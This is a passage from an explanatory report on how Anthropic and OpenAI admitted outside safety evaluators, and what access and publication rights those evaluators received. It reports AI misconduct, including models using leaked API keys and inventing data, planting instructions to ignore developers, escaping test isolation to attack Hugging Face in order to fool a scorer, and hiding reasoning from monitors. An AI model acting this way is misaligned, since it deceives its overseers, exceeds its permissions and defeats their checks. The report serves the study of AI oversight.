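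| Later in the month | OpenAI | Company and assessor agree on scope and access before testing | Assessors have "editorial independence", but the company may protect sensitive information and gets time to fix problems first |

Altman repeated the most memorable phrase from Anthropic's pledge but none of its terms. He didn't mention offices, how long the evaluators would stay or who would choose them. "We will do the same" could still mean that OpenAI accepted everything in Anthropic's offer, and people did take it to mean more than it said. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who later left OpenAI, as recalling that Altman had promised "continued, employee-like access". Amodei had used the word "ongoing", but Altman's post contains nothing like it. A vague reply like this lets a company get credit for its rival's whole promise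 and say later that it had only agreed to part.

When OpenAI did spell out terms, it used the phrase "editorial independence" where Anthropic had written "without editorial control." Anthropic's phrase rules out something the company might do, while OpenAI's describes the evaluator. A company could claim to respect that independence while still deciding what the evaluator sees and which facts are confidential. How much this matters is debatable, because Anthropic's phrase also left open what the company might redact.

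Agreeing on the scope in advance seems to me the larger change.

An evaluator studying how a model behaves during training might find a sign that managers ignored a warning before a launch. A member of the company's own risk team could follow it up, but an evaluator whose contract covers only training might first need permission from the company under examination.

Giving a company time to fix problems before publication is easier to defend. Security researchers commonly allow this, since announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay needs a deadline, though, or the company controls when the public learns about the problems.

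Anthropic had not settled its own terms either, and by early October both it and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. The arrangements that followed varied considerably, and OpenAI's November pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

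### Competing to disclose incidents

On 16 September, four days after the essay, OpenAI published the reporting framework it had promised over the wiki. The company uses "misalignment" for behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then look at what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside, and put the case on one of three tracks:

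- If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, there is no fixed limit, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes.

Employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule their view that the public should hear about a case. The slowest track will generally take complex cases involving third parties, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki takeover involved third parties, so the framework sets no deadline for the kind of incident that caused the outcry. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice in such cases, but it doesn't have to.

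The company released six reports along with the framework:

1. An unreleased model in the Astra family slipped instructions into the summaries it writes to keep track of long tasks, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
2. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves notes to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
3. A model that needed earnings figures for a California county searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for software, and used one without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
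4. Models uploaded files to public websites so that they would have something to cite. One had correctly worked out a list of large lakes, but the user wanted a source.
5. Models used an internal software store as a message board, exchanging answers between training exercises that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
6. Agents working together put a workbook on the public internet, although their instructions allowed only local files.

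These reports are useful because other developers can look for the same behaviour, and the second and third describe models deceiving the people they work for. But OpenAI had known about the incidents for weeks or months before disclosing them. The earliest dated from October 2025, and the company discovered the API key incident on 25 May, nearly four months before disclosing it. Even the Astra summaries, which it found on 9 August, went undisclosed for more than five weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under the new deadlines, disclosing a simple case should take about a week.

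OpenAI also warned that the six reports were not a full account and did not show how often or how badly models misbehave. OpenAI chose them, and its technical staff will choose the next ones. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but rested only on "their goodwill". An evaluator with access to the log of flagged cases could count how many OpenAI had decided not to publish, and outsiders would learn more from that count than from any six reports.

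Anthropic also had incidents to disclose. Its Claude models had got onto the open internet from test environments that Anthropic believed it had sealed, and from there into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate. OpenAI had already let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face breach, and METR had published its account on 26 August. The dates don't prove that Anthropic was copying OpenAI, but after that precedent a refusal would have been hard to explain. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also reported incidents in the same period and, like Anthropic, did so months after they happened.

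Competition works less well for incident reporting than for access. A company that reports six incidents looks worse than one that reports none, even if the first only looked harder. Silence isn't suspicious in the way Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires, because a company with nothing to report can't prove it. But a company can gain influence over the rules. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* offers the company's approach to others, and OpenAI told reporters that it hoped to inform shared standards and regulations. If rivals adopt the framework, they will also adopt OpenAI's definition of an incident and its open-ended third track.

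### Conviction, marketing or a staff revolt?

Commentators immediately disagreed about why this had happened. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions ranging from calling it a marketing ploy before a share offering to complaining that slowing down was nowhere near enough.

There is decent evidence that the leaders of the two companies had come to agree about the danger. Amodei and Pachocki had both signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and OpenAI had called for binding rules before Amodei published. OpenAI had also paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses are stronger evidence than a post on X, although OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test, so it had reason to stop and fix its containment anyway. The agreement also had limits. Altman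 saw no need to wait for the waiver that Amodei wanted, and the White House official who spoke to Curi complained that the companies "haven't agreed on anything".

The commercial reading starts with timing, since Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its share filing when Amodei published his essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown would suit a company in that position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. But weeks before selling its shares, a company that only wanted to please investors would be unlikely to invite outsiders in and let them publish whatever they found, unless it expected to control them. The strength of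 this reading therefore depends on the terms Anthropic went on to offer.

Altman put off OpenAI's own share offering on the day of the essay, but this may be only weak evidence against the commercial reading. His finance chief had told staff the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027, so OpenAI may have given up very little.

Staff pressure explains the timing best at Anthropic, where Amodei published four days after Coxon's posts. He had surely been thinking about evaluators for longer, but the resignation gave him a reason to publish that week. The pledge only partly answers Coxon's complaint that the companies were racing, because evaluators can monitor the companies without slowing them down.

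None of the three readings accounts for OpenAI's reporting framework, which the company promised under pressure from journalists, not Anthropic, after Reuters had exposed the wiki. Altman's access pledge, however, came within hours of Amodei's essay and used Amodei's own words, so it is about as clear a case of one company answering another as the industry has produced. Blumenthal's letter may have made Altman readier to make the pledge.

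The main objection in Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei is sincere, but thinks a company's interests will eventually conflict with its moral concerns. Amodei compares evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf argues that bank examiners have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR could publish a damning report on Anthropic or OpenAI, but it couldn't fine either company or stop a release.

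## What access did outside evaluators get after the pledges?

In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still trying to control what evaluators could publish. About a month after the September pledges, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, and gave up any right to veto their findings. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on much narrower terms.

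### Bargaining over publication

The talks were private until 13 October, when Reuters reported on them. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, just over three weeks after Amodei promised that evaluators would publish without it.

According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators would learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. One of the two said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since details of how Anthropic trains its models would be valuable to OpenAI. But staff are less likely to tell an evaluator about an ignored warning while a colleague listens, and an evaluator confined to one company can't compare its safeguards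 with a rival's.

Redaction is contentious for a similar reason. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that an outsider judging a model's risk can need information the company regards as crucial intellectual property. For instance, the way a company rewards a model during training may be both a commercial secret and the best explanation of why the model cheats. One existing contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential.

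Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could tell readers whether it had made major redactions.

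These replies narrow the story more than they contradict it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports, and OpenAI confirmed that it would keep redacting them. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, Mikita Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

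Anthropic's position changed quickly. One person told Reuters that the company's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, five days before the article appeared. By then, evaluators had been publicly pressing for better terms for weeks. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on minimum conditions had more than 200 signatures when the article appeared.

METR added its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access, Reuters reported. These requests are modest, since a company could still keep some secrets as long as readers knew it was doing so.

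### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic named its first evaluator, Accenture, on 18 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would attack models to find faults, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic also expected them to verify that it was keeping its safety commitments.

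Accenture and Anthropic expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Their agreement wasn't exclusive, so Accenture could evaluate other developers and Anthropic could bring in other evaluators. The agreement as written came close to what Amodei had promised six days earlier, but Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

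Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, was much more definite. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This is a step towards the private interviews METR wanted, but it doesn't guarantee that staff can talk to METR in private.

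METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can insist only on limited redactions, in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic also bars METR's staff from these areas, so if that restriction works, METR's drafts should rarely contain anything for Anthropic to remove.

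METR can also dispute a redaction in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Suppose METR found that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage because of a feature of the model's architecture. Anthropic could remove the description of the feature, but not the finding that the monitor fails. If METR thought readers needed the missing passage to judge how serious the failure was, it could say so, and Anthropic would have to defend removing it.

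METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

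Only METR was in the top tier in October. Anthropic said that its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those must include its partnership with Faculty, even though Anthropic had introduced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator.

SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It started in the lowest tier, which requires Anthropic's approval to publish. This falls short of Amodei's pledge that evaluators would publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights because it needs time to get to know new evaluators, but that reason is weaker here because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. SecureBio normally gives companies no authority to remove unfavourable findings, so either it made an exception for Anthropic,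 or Anthropic doesn't intend to use its approval rights to remove them.

Tiered access can give evaluators hoping for a higher tier a reason to go easy on the company that grants it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review was finished. Extending trust gradually makes sense, but Anthropic could reduce the pressure to be lenient by setting out in advance what an evaluator must do to move up.

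METR's six employees also have a great deal to cover. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and leave some unread. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none. His objection suggests checking whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable.

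ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. A company that chooses its evaluators can bring in one and drop another, and METR's access doesn't replace government testing.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, just over two months after Altman's pledge. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Depending on the task, these assessors would get source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They would also talk with the researchers and engineers responsible. These details come from OpenAI's post, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*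 quotes.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, or two years of work in total if they are there full time. They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
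- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the rest. A single clear example could disprove the claim about internal use, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts subversion once in every 10,000 sessions and Apollo examines 5,000 of them. Apollo would have about a 61% chance of seeing no attempts, even if it recognised every attempt in those sessions. If the claim about detecting the model's reasoning were also false, finding none would be even weaker evidence. The value of a reassuring report therefore depends on how much Apollo sees.

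Apollo and OpenAI have to agree on the limits of Apollo's access. Apollo can query checkpoints and see training code, datasets, records of how OpenAI rewarded models and, where available, records of the models' reasoning. Its access covers only particular claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders would find a breach hard to prove, because unflattering information about how a model was trained will often be a trade secret too.

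OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects the conclusion and their ability to judge it, and will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

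Under a stricter rule for what employees say, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning from a monitoring system. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the warning in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and Apollo couldn't see the relevant records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to the claim, and how this limited its conclusions. The rule sensibly stops an evaluator from publishing office rumour as fact, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that only its own staff know.

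METR's main assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model attempts many tasks and OpenAI rewards the behaviour it wants. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, using versions of the model saved during training, records of what the model did and reports from the monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within this run. The two organisations also had a preliminary agreement for a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but as of November they had not agreed on its scope.

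Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI runs after training to check whether a model behaves as intended. It will judge whether the tests are good enough and what they miss, using selected models, results and safety documents. According to Mowshowitz, it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

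Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of models during training to help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. This may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little way to check on the company. Apollo and Goodfire are paid for their work, while METR and Transluce are unpaid but may accept credits for computing power or for use of OpenAI's models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

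One of OpenAI's less-noticed terms lets the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, read the full reports and speak directly to the assessors. This comes close to the unfiltered line to the board that the AI Evaluator Forum asked for in its letter. If OpenAI removes important evidence from a public report, the committee can still see it.

### "An awkward overpromise"

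Many researchers did not accept that this was the employee-like access Altman had promised. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. OpenAI's staff use Slack, a messaging service, to discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report, so an evaluator who can read it may find a concern that nobody would think to mention in an interview.

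Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest people, but it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Employees with serious complaints about the company are among the least likely to make contact on those terms. Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions fit that count. They list researchers "who can provide context" among the resources for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

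Critics objected particularly to the narrow scope of METR's assessment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misbehaviour. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Nathan Calvin called the scope extremely narrow, though he thought all four collaborations were reasonable as a first step.

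The most important omission from all four agreements is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its own rules, which Mowshowitz considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo could conclude that a model doesn't subvert its training, and METR could find every fault in a training run, without either learning whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework when it decided to release the model. The second Transluce assessment would come closest to such a check, but in November it was only a stated intention.

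OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. It has probably kept that promise, since the accord didn't specify how such assessments should work. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that the September post now looked like "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

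OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

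OpenAI is right that the industry had not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI had plenty of proposals to choose from. Evaluators had published their minimum conditions in September, and METR had added its own terms in October. OpenAI had also written guidance itself. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* refers to a playbook on what outside assessments of frontier models need to disclose, including which system the evaluators tested and what tools it could use. Anthropic's arrangement with METR had been running for a month, so OpenAI could see that a rival was admitting evaluators on broader terms. Altman had promised employee-like access in September without an industry standard in place.

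A better defence of narrow assessments is that they can go deep. Krell worried that METR's six people at Anthropic, with access to everything, would read only part of it. Six people at OpenAI with four claims to assess and the relevant training records may reach firmer conclusions. Goodfire will even analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR. These are reasons to give evaluators a clear question, but not to make them get permission before following a lead beyond it.

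Apollo Research accepted less access than it had recently called necessary. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising assessments around a developer's safety claims, and warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

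The pilot uses Apollo's method without the access Apollo wanted. The word "towards" in the title of its November announcement seems to be an acknowledgement of this. Apollo may reasonably have thought that it would learn more from four months of limited access than from refusing to take part, and that a good first report would make it easier to ask for more access. But OpenAI can now cite the participation of four respected organisations as evidence that its terms are acceptable.

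### The two arrangements compared

The table applies the six questions from the beginning of this report to Anthropic's arrangement with METR and to OpenAI's four agreements.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
| Who pays? | METR says it takes no payment beyond free use of companies' products | OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire; METR and Transluce are unpaid but may accept credits |
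| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | What OpenAI agrees to for each assessment, without internal Slack |
| Whom may it talk to? | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Approved staff, in Apollo's case; the board's safety committee can also speak to assessors |
| What may it publish? | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions | Findings from the agreed work, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
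| What protects it? | It can dispute redactions in public | Apollo can explain in public how limits and redactions affected its work |

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the access they give. Anthropic lets METR assess the company's risks, incidents and practices in general, while METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to one training run. METR has the same expertise and the same record of handling confidential information in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from what the companies were willing to allow.

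METR as an organisation has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which also settles part of the October argument over trade secrets. If the companies did adopt a ban on working for two developers at once, it can apply only to individuals. METR could therefore still compare the two companies' safeguards one day, and both companies assume in their safety frameworks that somebody can do this. For now, METR has a much narrower view of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

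Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it has a downside. The right to dispute a redaction is useful only if evaluators are willing to exercise it, and a company can decline to invite back those who do.

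### The other companies

Google and Meta had let METR examine them before any company pledged employee-like access. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside frontier companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The assessment was a one-month pilot rather than a permanent presence, but it examined how the companies used AI internally, which tests of released products can't reveal.

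Meta has also used outside testers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026. The assessment covered sabotage, attempts to escape oversight and deliberate underperformance on tests. It is useful evidence about Muse Spark, but testing one model can't show whether Meta follows its own safety framework.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which is one page long and doesn't specify how independent reviews should work. A company could therefore try to satisfy it with anything from a short test to a permanent team. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

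Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the responsibility on each developer, and said at a conference in September that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. Nvidia could still become involved in outside evaluation, because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which Anthropic was considering as an evaluator in October. Microsoft didn't sign the accord, and the code of conduct it announced in September for its own models doesn't by itself let outsiders check whether the company complies.

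### Did better terms move the other company?

The pressure on Anthropic to change its position in October came from the evaluators and from Amodei's very specific promise. METR was in a strong position to bargain, because a company that wants to show it is open gains little from an evaluator that has publicly refused its terms. OpenAI did not prompt the change, since it had offered evaluators no better terms at the time and, according to Reuters, had been seeking the same control over what they published.

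OpenAI may have slightly loosened its restrictions on what evaluators could publish. In October it said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By November it had agreed that Apollo could explain how redactions affected Apollo's conclusions, which is closer to METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions. But Apollo considered this right essential and may have obtained it even without Anthropic's example.

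Anthropic's example seems to have had little effect on the access OpenAI gave. OpenAI had a month to study the METR arrangement, including its exceptions for customer data, privileged information and architecture, and could have copied it. Instead, it negotiated separate limits with each assessor. The example did strengthen critics' argument, because they could point to broader terms that a competitor had already accepted.

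A smaller exercise has spread more successfully. In March 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it published a similar study of OpenAI's systems, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking them. OpenAI then reached its preliminary agreement with METR on a broader test. A rival can match a short exercise more easily than a permanent presence because it knows in advance what the evaluators will look at and when they will leave.

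## What have outside reviews found, and what limited them?

Short exercises have produced most of the findings the public can judge so far. From the summer of 2025 to the autumn of 2026, outsiders tested models, checked a company's account of its own risks, investigated a breach and attacked a monitoring system. They found real problems, but what they could find depended on how much time they had and what data the company gave them.

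### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Both companies published their results on 27 August. Rivals are unusual overseers because they are as skilled as anyone at finding a model's faults and have a commercial reason to search hard for them.

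Anthropic's team tested whether models flatter users, try to preserve themselves, help people do harm or could undermine safety tests. It used simulated situations and switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* instead lists o4-mini among the models that resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The two accounts may describe different tests.

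Some of OpenAI's tests were for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. The models schemed in fewer than 25% of cases on average, and reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The Claude models were especially good at following a developer's rules when a user gave conflicting instructions. The test scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the rates don't show how often the models would scheme in ordinary use.

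Each company therefore published something flattering about its competitor, which counts in favour of the exercise. But each also knew that the other was about to report on its models, which gave it good reason to avoid harsh criticism. Neither company saw how the other trained its models or decided to release them. The results also dated quickly, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when they appeared. OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-5 flattered users and made things up much less than earlier models. There is no sign that Anthropic's findings caused that improvement.

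At the start of August, between the tests and their publication, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said that comparing rivals' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, so this kind of oversight didn't end, but the episode showed how easily a commercial dispute could end it. Musk's suggestion in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models would have the same weakness, and those developers have more to disagree about.

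### METR checks Anthropic's account of its own risks

A week before those results appeared, METR began a different kind of review, checking a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning they were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. The review took almost ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025.

METR saw far more than either company had seen of the other. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 did not need stricter safeguards. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of the model.

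METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that had to be true for the argument to work. One concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a company penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which would make the written reasoning much less useful as a warning. Anthropic first answered that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem for three of its models.

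This is the best example so far of what an outside reviewer can add. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead METR. It believed what it told METR, and it found the mistake because a reviewer with no stake in the answer asked for the evidence.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. METR suspected that Opus 4 could act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down, and that it might recognise a test without giving any sign. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had fixed the others.

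Anthropic also asked METR to assess its redactions publicly, which is unusual. METR reported that the redactions were small, were each marked in the public version where they occurred, and covered matters such as training methods that could plausibly help competitors. Only two mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details, but persuaded it to tell readers that they existed. METR had to trust Anthropic's estimate of computing power because it couldn't directly verify it, and readers had to rely on METR's account.

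The review had other gaps. METR wanted to interview staff who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. The checklist answers remain private. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but changed nothing, and METR says the process did not affect its conclusions or tone.

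### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much more hurried. A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach in July 2026, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to give METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt two days to investigate.

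METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hacking test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

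The investigators also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The usual explanation of the attack was that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. The evidence for the investigators' conclusion is only suggestive. An AI classifier reviewed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

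### How two days became six

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from so little time with the data. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August.

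During that visit, they tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agents behind only three of those. That is a tiny sample, and OpenAI's own search later found six. But when OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, it also concluded that the transcripts covered only around 30% of the activity. METR wrote in its second draft that the investigators could be missing important events.

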